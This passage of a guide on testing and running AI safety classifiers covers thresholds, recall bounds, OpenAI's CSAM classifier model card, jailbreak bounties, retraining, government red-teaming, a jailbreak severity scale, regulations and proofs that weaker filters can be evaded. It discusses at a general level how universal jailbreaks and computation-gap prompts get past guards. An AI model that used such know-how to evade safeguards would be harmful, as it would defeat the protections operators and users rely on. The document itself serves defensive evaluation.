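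Then the operator chooses the threshold from the cost of each error. If the guard's score were a true probability, the best threshold would be

$$t = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 0.02. Few guards are calibrated well enough to rely on the formula, so it's safer to count the errors at several thresholds and add them up, weighted by how bad they are. The invented figures below are for a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, with one false alarm as the unit for the totals.

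| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 50 | If a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 29,970 | 30,220 | 32,470 | **54,970** |
| 0.5 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,490 | **14,990** | 59,990 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 999 | **2,499** | 15,999 | 150,999 |

The best threshold is different for each cost ratio, but the exact ratio often matters little. At a ratio of 50, the two higher thresholds have almost the same cost, so the operator could choose between them based on other factors, such as how many flags its reviewers can read.

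The fifth step is to run the guard silently on live traffic, as Anthropic did for a month with its production classifiers. The guard scores every message, but the product doesn't act on its verdicts, and any older safeguards stay on. The operator learns how many flags to expect, how long the checks take, and whether some languages or groups of users get far more flags than others.

A silent run measures precision well but recall poorly. Suppose the guard flags 10,000 of a million messages, and reviewers find that 40 of a sample of 500 flags are correct, which suggests that about 800 of the flagged messages are harmful. If the reviewers also read 1,000 unflagged messages and find nothing harmful, up to 0.3% of the other 990,000 could be harmful, or nearly 3,000 misses. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 21% to 100%, so the operator needs the separate collection of harmful examples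 to measure it.

Finally, the operator switches on blocking, preferably for a small share of users first, and keeps a quick way to switch it off. The operator also has to decide what the product does when the guard crashes or takes too long. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the company's protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It treats an outage in which the main model keeps answering harmful questions as worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak is available. For risks like those, an error message is the better default, but a shop's chatbot could reasonably keep answering.

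### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the guard catches all 300 harmful examples in the final test. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* examples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 examples, *p* is about 1%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with one miss in every hundred harmful messages. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples without a miss. The limit rises quickly once the guard makes mistakes:

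| Misses in 300 harmful examples | Observed miss rate | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The calculation assumes that the examples are independent and resemble the harmful messages the guard will receive. In many tests, the examples are not independent. Before one release, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, which produced about 10,000 test items, and its safeguards blocked 99.7% of them. This is good evidence about many ways of asking those 25 questions, but for other questions the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to 10,000.

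An operator also breaks the assumptions by adjusting the guard after seeing the final test and then rerunning the same test. No sample size can account for an attacker who keeps looking for a message that gets past the guard.

A test set also needs a target, which isn't always 100%. In the same round of testing, Anthropic's safeguards blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, 72.3% of a virology test, and everything from an internal trial about planning an attack. The company hadn't expected to block everything in the two public sets, because their makers had left out the most dangerous questions.

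### A worked example: OpenAI's model card

An operator that buys a guard depends on its maker for much of this information. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its maker tested it, and where it does badly. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained that the tools for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) had almost no such documentation. In their experience, organizations routinely gave up on these tools because they couldn't evaluate them.

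On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that detects CSAM in images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. CSAM is a special case because the test images are illegal to possess, and OpenAI needed a partnership with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to train and evaluate the model. But the card's structure would suit any guard, with separate sections on offline tests, results by demographic group, live traffic, trials by outside partners, how OpenAI selected the launch version, intended uses and known limitations.

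Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the main results from live use and partner trials:

| Tester | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on users' uploads | An estimated 48% fewer flags than its existing tool, for about the same number of abusive images | Precision compared with the old tool |
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision among the highest scores |
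| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action |
| SafetyKit | The classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall on one kind of image |

OpenAI's comparison is the most useful of these for choosing which version to launch, because both tools ran on the same traffic. If flags fall to 52% of their old number and the number of correct flags stays the same, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. This matches OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The partners' figures can't be compared or averaged, because they measure different things on different platforms.

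The card's most serious problem is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. A small sample is unlikely to explain the gap of at least 23 points, since even with only 100 images in the group, the margin of error would be about 10 points. The cause is unknown. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the real effect depends on whether the test set resembles real cases, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look.

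An operator that knows about the gap can lower the threshold or send more borderline images to reviewers, and can ask OpenAI for evidence of improvement. Other makers' classifiers may have the same gap, but outsiders cannot tell because those makers publish no model cards.

ROOST lists weaker performance on the youngest children and no testing on video as limitations. According to the card, precision on a prepared test set can also differ greatly from precision on live traffic, which follows from how rare such images are. The outside praise for the card isn't fully independent, because ROOST makes Coop, a free review tool that OpenAI chose as a launch partner, and ROOST's president co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues.

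Publishing a guard's weak points could help people evade it. François and colleagues answer that attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that operators need to know about them to build other layers of protection. For data that outsiders can't hold, they propose that a trusted body keep a secure test set. Developers would submit their models and receive scores in a standard format. This arrangement would also prevent makers from training on the test, so it could be worth copying for ordinary guards.

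### Checks after release

After release, the operator has to keep checking that all traffic reaches the guard. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic said it planned to list its deployed models across products and test whether the safeguards worked consistently on all of them. The contractor platforms ran without biological classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026, so an operator's list has to include internal tools, pilot projects and suppliers' systems as well as public products.

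An operator can send a known harmful test message through every route each day and raise an alarm if no flag comes back. This simple check tests blocking and logging together and would probably have exposed the contractor gap within a day.

Developers can also create gaps by wrongly assuming that a service checks for everything and blocks what it finds. OpenAI's developer documentation describes an option that returns moderation scores along with the main model's answer. The model still answers as usual, so nothing gets blocked unless the developer's code acts on the scores. The option also doesn't support the CSAM classifier, which needs a separate request.

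Drift is a gradual change in the traffic or the main model that makes an old threshold wrong. A change in the number of flags per day can be a sign of drift. If a guard normally flags 500 messages a day, the count will usually vary by chance between about 455 and 545, so a count of 650 is worth investigating. The guard can also get worse while the count stays steady, if misses and false alarms rise together. The operator therefore also needs to label a small sample regularly, and to repeat the release test whenever the main model, the guard or the policy changes.

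#### Bug bounties and retraining

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. In 2025 Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons safeguards, with larger payments for better ones. In an earlier public challenge about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, and four of them went on to answer all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and at that pace the top reward would come to $520 an hour. The deployed classifiers are smaller than those used in the challenge, and Anthropic acknowledges that the deployed system could be less robust.

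A bounty works only if it pays more than selling the jailbreak, so Anthropic also hired firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available generally on no more than about 10–20% of days.

That estimate depends partly on fast retraining. Anthropic's method has a language model write many variations of a reported jailbreak, then trains a new classifier on them. To test it, the company split about 16,000 attack prompts by date and trained on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, though deploying the new classifier could take days. The later prompts came from the same exercise, so they probably resembled the earlier ones more than a truly new attack would.

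The quick fix also raised the false-alarm rate on a set of harmless graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Each quick fix therefore needs the false-alarm part of the release test before it goes live.

#### Appeals and verified access

Blocked users are the easiest source of information about false alarms, if they can see that a filter acted and have a way to appeal. A person should review each appeal and add the corrected verdict to the next test set. Appeals don't reveal what the guard wrongly let through, and people who don't speak the product's main language may be less likely to file them.

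The right to appeal matters more when a flag affects an account as well as a message. According to Newsroom America, when a user tries to find child abuse material, ChatGPT now gives a warning, removes the conversation, and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. A teacher or survivor whom the system wrongly flagged would need a quick way to reach a person.

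Professionals whose work looks harmful need more than case-by-case appeals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security specialists versions of its models that block fewer requests. Its three levels are Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants describe their work, prove who they are and confirm their security controls, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. For the highest level, Anthropic and the US government review each organization together.

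Checking the person as well as the text addresses the dual-use problem, but it also makes an approved account worth stealing. Defense customers must switch to phishing-resistant logins and stop using ordinary access keys by December 15, 2026. Until then, those keys expire every week. By default, Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse.

The program leaves out some legitimate users. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so an independent tester can't get the Red Team level. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Approval doesn't guarantee that the exemption works. According to the program's help page, customers who are still blocked should check whether their administrator has switched on their access.

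#### Testing by government institutes

GovAI describes evaluation before deployment as a way to set release conditions, design safeguards and refine them later. Government institutes do some of this testing for the largest developers. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested several versions of its classifiers. The institutes had access to the classifiers' scores and to models without safeguards, which let them find weaknesses faster than an outsider could. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

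In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required had risen sharply. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Hours of expert effort are a better measure of a guard's strength than a pass or fail, since a determined expert team may always succeed eventually. Small operators can't expect either institute to test their guards, but they can ask a testing company to report the same measure.

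### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

When someone does find a way past a guard, the operator has to decide how urgently to respond. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed that a company and a government could look at the same bypass and disagree completely about its seriousness. After that dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores them on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures |
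|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the same method works on |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

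Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero today.

Scoring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but the score can fall while the total danger rises. This would happen if every developer's safeguards became weaker together, because each new jailbreak would add little to what attackers could already get elsewhere.

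Adding the scores is also questionable. A well-known trick that helps attackers slightly could get the same total as a secret method that gives experts serious help, although most people would consider the secret method far worse. The reviewer can correct this by raising the level, but then the result depends more on the reviewer's judgment than on the formula.

A shared scale would have shown that Anthropic and the officials disagreed about capability gain in the Fable 5 dispute, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute by itself. Anthropic said other public models could do the same things, which would have put the gain at or near zero, while the officials' account would have put it close to the maximum. An independent tester could have measured the gain.

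### What the rules ask for

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most capable models, not to a company that builds a tutoring app on one of them. Developers who sign must use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. The code lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard but doesn't require it, and it sets no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate.

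The code requires signatories to test their models and monitor them after release. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

China's rules are far more specific. Its cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024, and a national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords, classifiers that cover all 31 of its listed risks, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that the provider updates monthly. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that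 it should answer.

The limit on needless refusals is a strength, because the EU code has no equivalent. But the samples can be as small as 300 questions, so a service that just passes, with 15 misses, could have a true miss rate of nearly 8%. Many of the listed risks are political, so a high score partly measures how well the service follows state censorship.

Under the Chinese text, providers should also check what users type and take measures such as suspending service after three violations in a row or five in a day. False alarms could therefore get harmless users suspended. For example, a user might send 100 harmless messages a day to a service that counts every flag as a violation. If the guard flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the user reaches five flags on about one day in 300. At 4.3%, the smaller HaloGuard's false-alarm rate on English test prompts, this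 happens on about two days in five.

### What no filter can guarantee

Some researchers have tried to prove that filters have limits that better training can't remove. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues make three arguments about a filter that judges the meaning of a main model's output. They assume that the model follows instructions well and can express the same content in many forms.

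- Some outputs are computer programs, and no general method can determine what every possible program will do.
- A filter can't judge content in a form that it has no means of interpreting.
- A user can assemble something harmful from answers that are each harmless, so a filter that judges each answer separately has nothing to flag.

The argument about programs matters least in practice. Virus scanners have the same theoretical limit and are still useful, and a filter can block anything it can't interpret, though this causes more false alarms. The argument about harmless parts is harder to answer, because blocking every harmless part would block ordinary users too. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and control who has access to what. Verified access and account-level monitoring do roughly this.

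*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, deals directly with a guard that is weaker than its main model. It proves that there can be main models for which no efficient prompt filter works. The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, including that some puzzles can't be solved without a certain amount of computation. A harmful request can then depend on work that the main model can afford and the filter can't. To the filter, these prompts look the same as harmless ones. For any filter *F* with too little computing power,

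$$\bigl|\,P(F \text{ flags a harmful prompt}) - P(F \text{ flags a harmless prompt})\,\bigr| \approx 0$$

The filter's recall on such prompts is therefore about equal to its false-alarm rate. A guard that flags 1% of harmless prompts would also catch only about 1% of such prompts, and changing the threshold would raise or lower both rates together. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting where filtering outputs is impractical for similar reasons.

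They conclude that filters outside the main model can't achieve safety, which follows if safety means a guarantee against every possible prompt. The theorem shows that such main models and prompts can exist, but it doesn't show that any current chatbot is such a model, or how often a real attacker could exploit the difference. It also doesn't contradict the experiments in which filters stopped most attacks.

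The proof also doesn't cover a guard with as much computing power as the main model, or a probe that reads the main model's activations. That makes both designs worth investigating, but it isn't evidence that they work. For an operator with an ordinary guard, the practical risk comes from upgrading the main model while keeping the same small guard, because each upgrade widens the gap in computing power that the proof depends on.
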